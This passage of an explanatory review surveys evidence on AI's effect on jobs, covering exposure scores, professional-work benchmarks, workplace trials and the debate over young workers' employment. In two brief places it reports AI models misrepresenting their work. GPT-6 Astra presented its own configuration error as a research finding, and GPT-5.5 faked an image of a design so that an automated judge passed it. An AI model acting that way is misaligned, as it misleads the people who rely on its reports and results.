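Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, find a similar gap without using the 2023 ratings. They had a language model simulate a worker doing each task with a chatbot's help and estimate the time saved at each step. They estimate that models could save substantial time on at least half the tasks in 47% of US occupations. But people made little use of Claude for 79% of the tasks with substantial predicted savings. Apart from limits inherent to chatbots, such as being unable to handle objects, the main obstacles were privacy rules and companies' own closed software. The language model may well have overestimated the time saved, so the true gap could be smaller.

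Some evidence suggests that use is a better guide to jobs than the ratings are. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects slightly slower job growth to 2034 in occupations with more observed exposure, by 0.6 percentage points for every 10 points of coverage. Anthropic found no such relationship with beta alone. But the Bureau's projections are forecasts, so this shows only that the measure agrees with the Bureau's expectations.

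### Tests on real work

OpenAI introduced GDPval, its test of professional work, in *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (September 2025). In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) report that professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from the kind of work they do. The test has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each of 44 occupations, and each takes a person about seven hours on average. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company must prepare a quote from a price list and make sure it meets international standards. Experts compare the model's work with a professional's and choose the better one or call it a tie.

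When OpenAI released the test, a competitor's model, Claude Opus 4.1, did best, matching or beating the professionals on just under half of the tasks. Brand and Burnham (2026) report in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties. The 83% that Lichtenberg reports for May 2026 appears to be a later score on the same test.

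The Remote Labor Index gives a much lower figure. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, built it with Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. It consists of 240 paid projects that freelancers had already completed through the online marketplace Upwork. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page, the average project took 29 hours and cost $633, though half took under 12 hours and half cost under $200. Three reviewers compare the model's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the model's as at least as good.

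At the launch in October 2025, the best system passed on 2.5% of projects. In July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 passed on about 16% (Import AI, 2026), and the leaderboard now lists it at 15.8%. Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%.

Some of that increase probably comes from giving the models more time, better tools and larger budgets. The first models tested had one hour per project and little of the relevant software installed. By July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI that criticised drafts until they met its standard. The spending limit rose from $30 per project to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5. A typical client paid the freelancer $200, so a model that passed the test wouldn't always be much cheaper.

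The July scores may already understate what the models of December 2026 can do. Many RLI projects require a model to operate ordinary computer programs, and models have become better at this. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of that skill, compared with 65.7% for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and took about half as long per task.

### Why GDPval and the Remote Labor Index disagree

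GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, although it ran at a higher effort setting on GDPval. Stricter judging on the Remote Labor Index probably explains little of the gap, because in both tests people compare the model's work with a professional's and count a tie as a success.

GDPval and RLI differ mainly in the kind of work they test. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, and models usually produce documents or spreadsheets. RLI leans towards visual and audio work, such as floor plans, animated advertisements and musical arrangements. Models are much better at text. Even Fable 5, asked to redesign an engagement ring, produced a 3D model that the Center for AI Safety calls unprofessional.

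Brand and Burnham also point to project length, since RLI's projects take about four times as long as GDPval's. The July results count against this explanation, though it seemed reasonable in February. Models did no worse on RLI projects that had taken people longer, and if anything did slightly better. For example, they couldn't transcribe a piece of music, which a trained musician can do quickly, but they finished in a few minutes some coding that takes people hours.

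APEX-Agents, a third test that Brand and Burnham review, also shows that task length isn't the main problem. Its tasks come from investment banking, consulting and corporate law and take experts only about two hours, yet the best score in February was 30%. The task writers deliberately made them hard for models, and models have to find what they need among files from unrelated projects, whereas GDPval supplies only the relevant files.

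Test designers also choose which fields to include. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy. They prefer fields where advanced models could have the most impact, such as chip design and quantitative trading. Their approach makes sense for tracking the best models, but GDPval's is better for estimating effects on employment, because far more people do office administration than design chips.

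GDPval and RLI don't test whether a model can do a whole job. Each gives the model one complete set of instructions and collects one result, so the model never has to find out what a client really wants. RLI also excludes projects that involve dealing with clients directly, such as tutoring and customer service. Brand and Burnham conclude that AI with very high scores would change how people do these jobs, with more delegating and checking, but that even those scores wouldn't show that AI could replace the workers.

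### Can AI do a researcher's job?

Epoch AI has run a test that comes closer to a real job. It gave six models 11 tasks that its own staff do, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to find background information and use the same kinds of tools as employees. The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that staff have to meet, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026).

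Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work, so that result does not mean the work is two-thirds of the way to being automated. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of answers too low, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A researcher who has to look for errors like that may not save much time. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that neither of those newer models met the standard in a later round either.

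The test is small, and its design makes AI look slightly less capable than it is. Epoch removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If a test drops tasks once models can do them, its average score can stay low even while AI takes over more of the work.

| Test | Source of tasks | What the score counts | Best scores |
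|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Written by professionals from their kind of work | Work as good as or better than a professional's | Just under 50% (September 2025), 74% (February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects that clients paid for | Work a client would accept as at least as good as the freelancer's | 2.5% (October 2025), 15.8% (July 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Written by bankers, consultants and lawyers | Meeting a list of requirements, marked by an AI | 30% (February 2026) |
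| Epoch AI's test | Its employees' work | Share of the employee requirements met | 65% (October 2026) |

### From what AI can do to what happens to jobs

Even if a model passed every one of these tests, an employer would still have to decide whether to use it. *Position* (Lee, 2026), an economics paper addressed to AI researchers, lists what affects that decision, including cost, access to data, managers' beliefs and whether staff accept the system. Epoch could automate its charts as soon as a model was good enough, because it had no patient records to protect and no regulator to ask, but a hospital might take years to automate a task that is no harder.

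Past experience is also a reason to be cautious about using exposure scores as forecasts. Anthropic notes that an earlier attempt to measure which jobs companies could move abroad identified about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable, but ten years later most of them had seen healthy employment growth.

These tests also can't measure how much more work customers would buy if it became cheaper. RLI measures how many old Upwork projects a model could complete, but clients may want different things once they have the model. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork from November 2026, finds that demand for freelance services is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more work. But clients may be giving freelancers fewer projects of other kinds, so freelancers aren't necessarily better off overall.

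Finally, an exposure score applies to a whole occupation, so it doesn't show which workers would lose work. A trainee permit clerk and one with twenty years' experience both score 0.44, even if the trainee mostly writes letters and the senior clerk mostly handles disputes at the counter. The council could dismiss either of them, or keep both and hire nobody next year.

### The TechEquity review

The advocacy group TechEquity argues that people hear too much about exposure and too little about its limits. For *AI & Jobs*, it read 28 of the studies that news and opinion articles cite most. It counted 13 that find AI is causing or will cause significant job displacement, 13 that find the effect unclear, and two that predict new jobs will make up for any losses. It complains that widely cited research often treats AI companies' data as sufficient, and that more than half of the displacement studies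 used an AI model to judge what AI can do.

The count covers studies that journalists cite, so it can't show which view has better evidence. It is also hard to reconcile with TechEquity's claim that the more cautious studies don't make headlines, because TechEquity chose all 28 studies for how often the media cite them, and nearly half were cautious.

TechEquity is right that news coverage can make research sound more alarming than it is. Angelo (2026) covered Anthropic's March study for *Fortune* in *Anthropic just mapped out which jobs AI could potentially replace*, under a headline that called a "Great Recession for white-collar workers" "absolutely possible". In the study, that phrase refers to a hypothetical doubling of unemployment in the most exposed occupations, which Anthropic used to show how large an effect its method could detect. The study found no clear rise in unemployment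 in those occupations.

This example also weakens any suggestion that AI companies' data leads to alarming conclusions. Anthropic used its own records and still found little effect on employment so far. Eloundou and colleagues, mostly from OpenAI, used a government list of tasks and said that exposure doesn't distinguish between helping workers and displacing them. TechEquity says the method measures whether AI could do a task as well as an expert and includes the assumption that employers will then replace the worker. Both claims are wrong for the best-known score, which measures whether a person could work twice as fast with AI and includes no assumption about what employers do. People who quote the score as a number of lost jobs are adding the assumption that employers will replace workers.

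The objection to AI judges is stronger when they assess finished work than when they rate tasks. When GPT-4 rated tasks for Eloundou and colleagues, its average beta was 0.34, close to the 0.30 from people. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for RLI and adjusted it until it agreed with people about older models, but the judge then gave GPT-5.5 a pass rate of 17.9%, while human reviewers gave it 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom design, and catching that required opening the 3D file. The automated judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could be useful for tracking progress but not for measuring how much work AI can do.

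TechEquity's complaint about data is most convincing for measures of use. Lee points out that many usage records are proprietary or inconsistent, which makes it hard to draw conclusions about the whole workforce. As a result, researchers often rely on the same few sources. Wan and colleagues used Anthropic's records to show that use is low. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study from the investment firm Apollo, used the same records to estimate effects on wages and employment. Anthropic's model, Claude, is especially popular with programmers. If the records exaggerate AI use in programming and miss it in, say, insurance offices, studies that rely on them will share the error, and comparing those studies won't reveal it.

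## Experiments and case studies inside workplaces

To measure how much more workers get done with AI, researchers compare workers or firms that have it with others that don't. Exposure scores and capability tests don't measure this. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond made such a comparison in an early large study of more than 5,000 customer-support agents. The agents' employer gave them an AI assistant at different times, starting in late 2020, so the researchers could compare agents who already had it with those still waiting. The assistant suggested replies, which agents could use or ignore. Productivity rose by 14%, as Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) note in *Beliefs about Bots*, and less experienced agents gained most.

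### Programmers

Most of the best recent studies are about programmers, whose tools record much of what they do. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company each gave randomly selected developers an AI assistant that suggests the next piece of code. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines the three trials, which covered 4,867 developers, and estimates that the assistant increased completed tasks by 26%. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of about 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers again gained the most.

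METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, got the opposite result in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen programmers submitted 246 tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. With so few people, the true slowdown could have been anywhere from 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown would mean the programmers were wrong to think AI had saved them time.

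METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. With AI, tasks took the returning programmers 18% less time and the new recruits 4% less, but neither result was statistically distinguishable from zero. METR thinks the true gain was larger, because the trial missed the people and tasks that AI helps most. Some programmers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. The 2025 slowdown is therefore a poor measure of how AI affects programmers now, but METR has no reliable figure to replace it.

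Surveys don't settle how much AI helps workers. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI helped them. The median answers were that it made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. The gap may exist because people use AI to build things they would otherwise have skipped, such as an interactive dashboard that a project doesn't really need. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the programmers in the first trial had been.

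Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied the work records of tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers from January to April 2026. Some had started using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI, agents that can carry out several programming steps by themselves. The researchers estimate that these engineers merged 24% more pull requests (batches of changes submitted for inclusion in the main code) than they would have without the agents. Microsoft's engineers already had AI assistants in their code editors, so the 24% is in addition to any gains from those.

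But nobody assigned the agents at random. An engineer's odds of trying Copilot CLI were about three times as high when more than a quarter of the engineers under the same senior manager used it as when none did. Teams that take up new tools quickly may differ from other teams in ways the researchers couldn't fully adjust for.

### More code, but not much more software

Writing code is only one stage in making software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where many programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, because many developers who appear not to use AI now use it privately.

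Developers who adopted code completion, then interactive agents and then autonomous agents produced about 17 times as many lines of code as before. They saved 2.8 times as many sets of changes, worked on 1.5 times as many projects and released 1.3 times as many pieces of software. Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the steps people still do, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release.

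They express this as an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. Their estimate is 0.25, which is very low. If code and human review count equally towards finished software and reviewers' time is fixed, an elasticity of 0.25 means that doubling the code produces 21% more software, and an unlimited amount of code produces only 26% more.

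Customer demand may be another limit. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. Developers were adding more new apps in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't grown in any of the four. Either the extra apps aren't very good or people haven't found them yet. If they aren't very good, firms have little reason to hire more programmers to make more.

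*Mapping AI into Production*, a 2026 working paper from the business school INSEAD, reports a trial outside programming that measured results for whole firms. Researchers told some of 515 fast-growing startups how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. All the startups could use AI, so the trial tested the value of knowing where to use it. Those that got the information found 44% more uses for AI than the others, completed 12% more tasks and earned 1.9 times as much revenue, with the largest gains among the most successful tenth.

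The successful startups' demand for labour was no different from that of the others. Their success didn't require anyone in the trial to lose a job, but they didn't create jobs in proportion to their sales either. If they won customers from competitors, any job losses would be at firms outside the trial.

### Why productivity doesn't settle the number of jobs

Lindsey Raymond, one of the three researchers behind the customer-support study, has since looked at hiring. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, set out how productivity and employment are related. The number of people a firm needs in a particular group is

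people = total work × the group's share of it ÷ output per person.

Trials like those at Microsoft and Accenture measure output per person. The amount of work a firm wants done depends on demand, as at the accounting firm, but the firm also has to decide who does that work.

Suppose a firm has ten junior and ten senior programmers, each group does half the work, and the firm wants no more software than before. If AI raises everyone's output by 26%, as in the three company trials, the firm needs about eight of each. If seniors also use AI to do some of the work they used to give juniors, and the juniors' share falls from 50% to 40%, the firm needs six or seven juniors and nine or ten seniors.

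The gain per person is the same in both cases. Even if it were larger for juniors, as it was in the customer-support study, the firm might still want fewer of them. Managers may also cut hiring because of what they expect AI to do, before anyone's output has changed.

### Firms that adopted GitHub Copilot

Comparisons between firms that use AI and firms that don't are encouraging about jobs. SIEPR reports that employment at firms adopting enterprise AI grew by 10% over the next two years. *Firms' GitHub Copilot adoption and labor market outcomes for software engineers* links adoption of the coding assistant to a 3–5% higher monthly chance of hiring software engineers, mostly at entry level.

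Raymond and Dillon found that early adopters were larger than other firms and had hired faster before Copilot existed, which complicates comparisons between them. When they compared eventual adopters with other firms before and after November 2022, the same adopters showed a 10% fall in technical hiring and a 7% rise in technical headcount. These results could be used to argue either that AI destroys jobs or that it creates them. But adopters had hired many people in the 2021 boom, which made their later hiring look weak and their later headcount look strong.

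Raymond and Dillon avoided this problem by using the dates of contract reviews. The 5,414 firms they studied, which employ 38% of US programmers, were already paying GitHub to store and manage their code. A large firm's lawyers, security staff and purchasing staff must approve new software before the firm can adopt it, and it's easiest to get them together at a scheduled review of an existing contract. GitHub and its customers had set the review dates before Copilot's business version went on sale in January 2023. The timing of the reviews therefore gave some firms an early chance to buy Copilot for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans.

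A year after their review, firms were 19 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting for one, and their monthly technical hiring was 7.6% lower. If the whole difference came from the extra adopters, the effect on those firms must have been several times larger. Raymond and Dillon estimate that they made 29% fewer technical hires per quarter. Their summary reports this figure, but it is much less certain than the 7.6%, because the data are consistent with anything from a 61% fall to a 9% rise.

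They also checked whether the reviews coincided with general budget cuts. Reviews before Copilot's launch had no effect on technical hiring, and reviews after it had no effect on the hiring of accountants. Both results make Copilot a more likely cause. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot.

The study found no detectable rise in people leaving or change in headcount, but it could have missed a small fall in headcount. The average firm in the study had 823 technical workers and hired about 18 a month. A 7.6% cut in hiring means 16 fewer hires over a year, or 2% of the technical workforce, which is too small for the study to detect. At that rate, the gap would take about two years to become detectable.

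The fall was concentrated among juniors whose work is mostly coding. Raymond and Dillon estimate that firms induced to adopt Copilot hired about 40% fewer junior software engineers, though this estimate is also very uncertain. The firms hired about as many experienced engineers as before but became pickier. New experienced hires had 1.3 more years since their first degree and were more likely to have a postgraduate one. There was no similar fall for juniors in roles with less coding, such as cybersecurity. Hiring of junior engineers fell even though novices had gained the most from AI in the three company trials.

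Technical hiring at these firms fell by 29% between 2022 and 2024, and Raymond and Dillon attribute between a tenth and a half of that fall to Copilot. The higher figure assumes that every adopter reacted as strongly as those that adopted because of a review. Copilot can't have caused the whole slump, because it began in March 2022, ten months before firms could buy Copilot.

### Freelancers, translators and radiologists

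Freelance work is a good place to look for early effects of AI because clients can stop hiring freelancers without dismissing anyone. In *Winners and losers of generative AI* (2025), Teutloff and colleagues sorted job advertisements on a large freelance platform by whether ChatGPT could do the work. Demand for writing, translation and similar skills fell 20% to 50% below its expected trend, with the sharpest drop in jobs lasting one to three weeks. Demand for people to build AI chatbots nearly tripled.

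*Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) uses companies' payment records to compare spending on freelance marketplaces with spending on AI. Among the firms most exposed to AI, each dollar cut from freelance labour was accompanied by only three cents of extra spending on AI. AI may not have replaced all of that labour, since some firms may have finished their projects or given the work to their own staff. But if even a third of the cut came from AI taking over work, the firms still saved most of what they had been paying for that work.

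Translators have competed with free software since Google launched Google Translate in 2006. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics still counted about 75,000 jobs for interpreters and translators in 2024. But Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes, in *Lost in Translation* (2025), found that the number of translators grew more slowly in parts of the United States where people used Google Translate more. They estimate that without machine translation there would have been about 28,000 more translator jobs by 2023. The Bureau's count combines written translation with interpreting, so growth in one could hide a fall in the other.

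Job prospects look better in radiology. In 2025, nine years after Hinton told people to stop training radiologists, US hospitals offered a record 1,208 radiology training places, as Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress*. Hospitals are still taking on beginners, the group in which Raymond and Dillon found the first cuts in programming. But radiology is a poor model for most office work, because a doctor is legally responsible for the result, whereas nobody needs a licence to write code or translate a brochure.

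### What German tax advisers planned to do

Brüll and colleagues tested whether employers would change their plans if they learned that more of their staff's work could be automated than they thought. Between November 2024 and April 2025, they surveyed 1,736 German tax advisers, most of whom ran small firms. The advisers estimated the share of core work in four occupations that computers could already do. The researchers then showed a random selection the official estimates from Germany's Institute for Employment Research, which were nearly always higher.

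| Occupation | Official estimate of automatable core tasks | Advisers who had guessed lower | Average rise in estimate after seeing all four figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax clerk | 100% | 99% | 13 points |
| Certified tax assistant | 80% | 94% | 12 points |
| Tax adviser | 62% | 98% | 9 points |
| Auditor | 57% | 89% | 9 points |

Advisers who revised their estimates expected automation to make profits grow by an extra 2.6 percentage points and wages by only an extra 0.3. They also became more likely to plan training for their staff. Their hiring and dismissal plans for the next three years did not detectably change, and neither did their firms' later job advertisements.

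German tax firms have unusual reasons to keep their clerks. In 2023 there were more than 3.5 vacancies for every unemployed tax clerk. A government schedule fixes many of the fees, so a firm whose clerks work faster can't cut prices much to attract clients, but it can take on more clients. The law requires a licensed adviser for some filings. Some clients still hand over a box of receipts at the end of the year and want a person to explain the result.

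The official estimates weren't news about generative AI either. The estimate for clerks was 100% because bookkeeping and payroll software could already handle most of their listed tasks. An adviser who had used such software for years and still needed clerks had little reason to lay them off after seeing that number. The adviser would learn something new from a model that could sort the shoebox and answer the client's questions. US executives are less relaxed. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 of them, who expected AI to reduce overall employment slightly, with larger companies planning the biggest cuts in routine clerical posts.

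### Older tools, volunteers and short periods

Workplace studies give good evidence that AI raises output in particular kinds of office work, though their estimates of the increase differ. The contract-review study provides the strongest evidence on employment, because firms did not choose the timing of their reviews. But its data end in June 2025, when Copilot mainly completed code and answered questions in a chat window. The business version of Claude Code, which can carry out a programming task from start to finish, came out two months later. Agents like that could replace more junior work and perhaps some senior work. Raymond and Dillon also think it possible that firms expected too much of AI and will hire again once they run short of experienced people.

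These studies also cover short periods. Raymond and Dillon mostly measure effects after one year, and Murphy-Hill and colleagues after four months. A firm can freeze hiring in a week but may need years to reorganise its work or think of new products that need more people. Early studies are therefore likely to detect hiring freezes before any new jobs, though they may also miss later layoffs.

Volunteers bias the results in both directions. METR's second trial lost the programmers who most wanted to use AI, so the gain it measured was probably too small. At Microsoft, engineers who expected to benefit could start early, so the gain measured there may have been too large. The German researchers emailed more than 80,000 addresses and got 1,736 usable replies, and advisers who answered a survey about automation may think differently from those who ignored it.

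Even a perfect study of one firm can't show what happened to the people it didn't hire. If a bank buys Copilot and then turns down a graduate, its records won't show whether the graduate found a programming job at a smaller company or is still looking.

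## Young workers in exposed occupations

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use payroll records from thousands of employers to track young people's employment across many occupations from before ChatGPT's release to June 2026. The title refers to the canaries miners used to take underground because gas overcame the birds first. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think young people in exposed occupations may likewise feel the effects of AI before anyone else.

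### The payroll records and the six facts

ADP runs payroll for firms that employ more than 26 million people in the United States. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use a sample of firms that ADP served every month from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees at any one time. Keeping the set of firms fixed prevents new ADP clients from being counted as new hiring, but it also excludes firms founded after January 2021. In the November 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, the sample had 250,000 to 350,000 people aged 22 to 25 each month. The government's monthly household survey covers only about 50,000 employed people of all ages, too few to track young workers in particular occupations.

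Brynjolfsson and colleagues divide workers into six age groups (22–25, 26–30, 31–34, 35–40, 41–49, and 50 and over). They sort occupations into five groups by beta, the exposure score, using GPT-4's ratings of the tasks. For the period since November 2022 they report six facts:

1. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations by about 4%, so there is no sign of widespread job loss.
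2. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three. People aged 35 to 49 in the same exposed occupations gained about 10%.
3. The gap among the young has widened, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.
4. The gap comes from less hiring. Young workers in exposed occupations have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs, by at least as much as those in the least exposed.
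5. The gap is largest where people use Claude to do tasks outright. An occupation with clearly more of this use than average (one standard deviation) had about 10 percentage points less employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds, and about four points less among 26- to 30-year-olds. Use of Claude as an assistant shows no such pattern.
6. Base pay has hardly diverged. Among young new hires, starting pay shows no clear relationship with exposure.

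They suggest that AI more easily replaces knowledge learned from textbooks and written procedures than knowledge picked up through practice. Recent graduates mostly have the first kind. To test this, they had a language model score 7,514 job titles for how much the work relies on each kind. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in jobs that rely heavily on textbook knowledge, and older workers' employment grew faster in jobs that rely on practice. But the result for young workers is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees, so it may show only that graduate jobs did badly.

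### What the 19% gap means

In November 2022, the two most exposed fifths of occupations employed about 57 of every 100 people aged 22 to 25 in the sample. By June 2026 they employed about six fewer, while the other occupations employed about four more. Total employment in the age group therefore fell by only about 2%, so the 19% is not the share of young people's jobs that disappeared.

Some of those four may be people who would have become programmers or customer-service agents a few years earlier. If so, each of them widens the gap twice, once as a job missing from the exposed occupations and again as a job added to the occupations they are compared with.

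### How the comparison works, and how it can mislead

This is a form of difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in a less affected one. The table shows made-up counts of young workers in one town.

| | 2022 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed occupations | 200 | 180 | −20 |
| Less exposed occupations | 200 | 210 | +10 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −30 |

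If the exposed occupations had added ten young workers, as the others did, they would now employ 210. They employ 180, so the estimated effect of AI is a loss of 30 jobs, or 14% of 210. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate their 19% the same way.

The estimate is right only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without AI. Suppose the town's records for 2018 show 220 young people in exposed occupations and 190 in the others. Then the exposed group also lost 30 jobs relative to the other group between 2018 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The later loss would be a continuation of that trend, and the best estimate of AI's effect would be zero.

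Or suppose there was no earlier trend, but the ten extra workers in less exposed occupations are people who couldn't get exposed jobs. Without AI, the less exposed group would have stayed at 200, so the true loss in exposed occupations is 20. This kind of double counting could affect the 19%.

A third possibility is that something else hurt the exposed occupations after 2022, such as a rise in interest rates that made the town's banks stop recruiting. Researchers can check for this by adding older workers to the comparison. If older workers in exposed occupations also lost ground, the cause probably affected the whole occupation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no comparable gap among experienced workers, which makes a general slump in those occupations less likely. But this check can't rule out a hiring freeze with some cause other than AI, because any hiring freeze hurts the young most.

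### From 13% to 19%

| Version | Data up to | Comparison | Headline gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | Within firms, adjusted for changes affecting the whole firm | 13% |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | Within firms, adjusted in the same way | 16% |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | Two most exposed fifths against the other three, unadjusted | 19% |

The method changed before the last of these figures, so the rise from 13% to 19% overstates how much the gap grew. On the new measure, the gap was already 15% in July 2025. Two of the six percentage points therefore come from the new measure, and the other four from growth in the gap since then.

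Brynjolfsson and colleagues chose the new measure because it is simpler and requires no modelling. They also improved how they match job titles to exposure scores, and filled in missing titles from the same person's other records. After these changes, the original method gives a weaker result. Under the August 2025 rules for including firms, the estimate for the most exposed fifth has more than halved, to about 5%, and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimate for the next fifth has held up, at about 12%. Under looser rules, both estimates are distinguishable from zero, at about 7% and 11%.

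This matters because the within-firm comparison rules out more alternative causes. If a firm cuts jobs throughout the company because it is short of money, the original method adjusts for that, but the new one doesn't. The raw gap has grown over the past year, but the evidence that AI explains it has not strengthened to match.

### Higher interest rates

Two economists at Google, Iscenko and Curto Millet, offer the most detailed criticism in *Looking for the Ladder* (2026). They blame the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, for raising interest rates by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023 (Axios, *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI*, 2026). They argue that information, finance, and professional and technical services are especially sensitive to borrowing costs. These industries employ about 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth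 of occupations, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2026) replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* by estimating how much employment in each occupation responds to interest rates. Exposed occupations were less sensitive than average. Construction, for example, depends heavily on interest rates and has little exposure to AI. When they adjust for this sensitivity in the August 2026 version, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths hardly changes.

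Both sides cite the same research, a 2020 paper by Gregor Zens and colleagues. Iscenko and Curto Millet conclude from it that higher interest rates hit easily automated work hardest, but work that older software could automate isn't necessarily work that a language model can do. The paper's estimates are also weak evidence about what happened in 2022, because they come from interest-rate changes before 2020, mostly reflect effects on goods-producing industries, and don't distinguish young workers from old.

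Interest rates stopped rising in 2023 and then fell, yet the gap kept widening until at least June 2026. Firms can take a while to respond to cheaper borrowing, but such a long delay makes interest rates an unconvincing explanation for the recent widening. They remain a good explanation for some of the early decline.

### Over-hiring in technology

Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back from 2022. If that caused the gap, the gap should shrink when researchers leave those companies out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues removed all computer occupations, which made almost no difference, and then all technology firms, which made the gap only slightly smaller. These results also count against another possible cause, a 2022 change in US tax rules that made software development more expensive.

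Banks and consultancies may have over-hired too, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked at a smaller set of firms with records back to 2018. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020. Relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic rise by November 2022, and the other 17 took relative employment below its 2018–19 level.

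A correction after over-hiring should end near the level where the boom began, or fall below it for a while and then recover. Three and a half years of further decline don't fit that pattern well. But the two groups clearly did not move together before ChatGPT, so it is risky to use one to predict the other after its release.

### Did the decline start too early?

Iscenko and Curto Millet's best argument is that much of the fall in young people's employment came before many companies were using AI. In the original version of the study, almost half the fall among young software engineers and customer-service workers had happened by June 2023. Companies couldn't build their own software on the model behind ChatGPT until March of that year, and the business version of ChatGPT came out in August. At the end of 2023, fewer than 10% of large US businesses planned to use AI to produce goods or services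 in the next six months.

Job advertisements started falling even earlier. In an analysis of 238 million advertisements, Iscenko and Curto Millet found that vacancies in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, at least seven months before ChatGPT was released. Advertisements for junior and senior posts then fell roughly in parallel, though one would expect junior posts to fall faster if firms were using AI to replace juniors in particular.

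They also show why a general hiring freeze can look as if it targets young workers. If an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and for a year nobody is hired or loses a job, the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and leave the group, and no new 22-year-olds join it. Older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them.

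This makes the lack of a gap among experienced workers weaker evidence that AI is the cause. It also makes the fourth fact, that the gap comes from hiring, much less informative, since a hiring freeze with any cause would produce it. A freeze would open a gap among young workers only if it were deeper in exposed occupations, and the job advertisements suggest that it was.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they find a similar gap among people aged 18 to 21 and in jobs that don't require a degree, where people enter exposed and less exposed occupations at more similar ages, so ageing should affect both alike. They concede part of the point about timing. When they adjusted for changes affecting whole firms, the decline became noticeable only in 2024, and they attribute the earlier fall at least partly to other causes.

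AI is a much more plausible cause if the losses started in 2024, because companies had usable tools by then. A 2024 start also means that the 19% figure, which is measured from November 2022, includes losses that AI probably didn't cause. Raymond and Dillon's study of GitHub Copilot also supports a later effect, since hiring responded only to contract reviews held after Copilot went on sale.

### Weak demand for graduates

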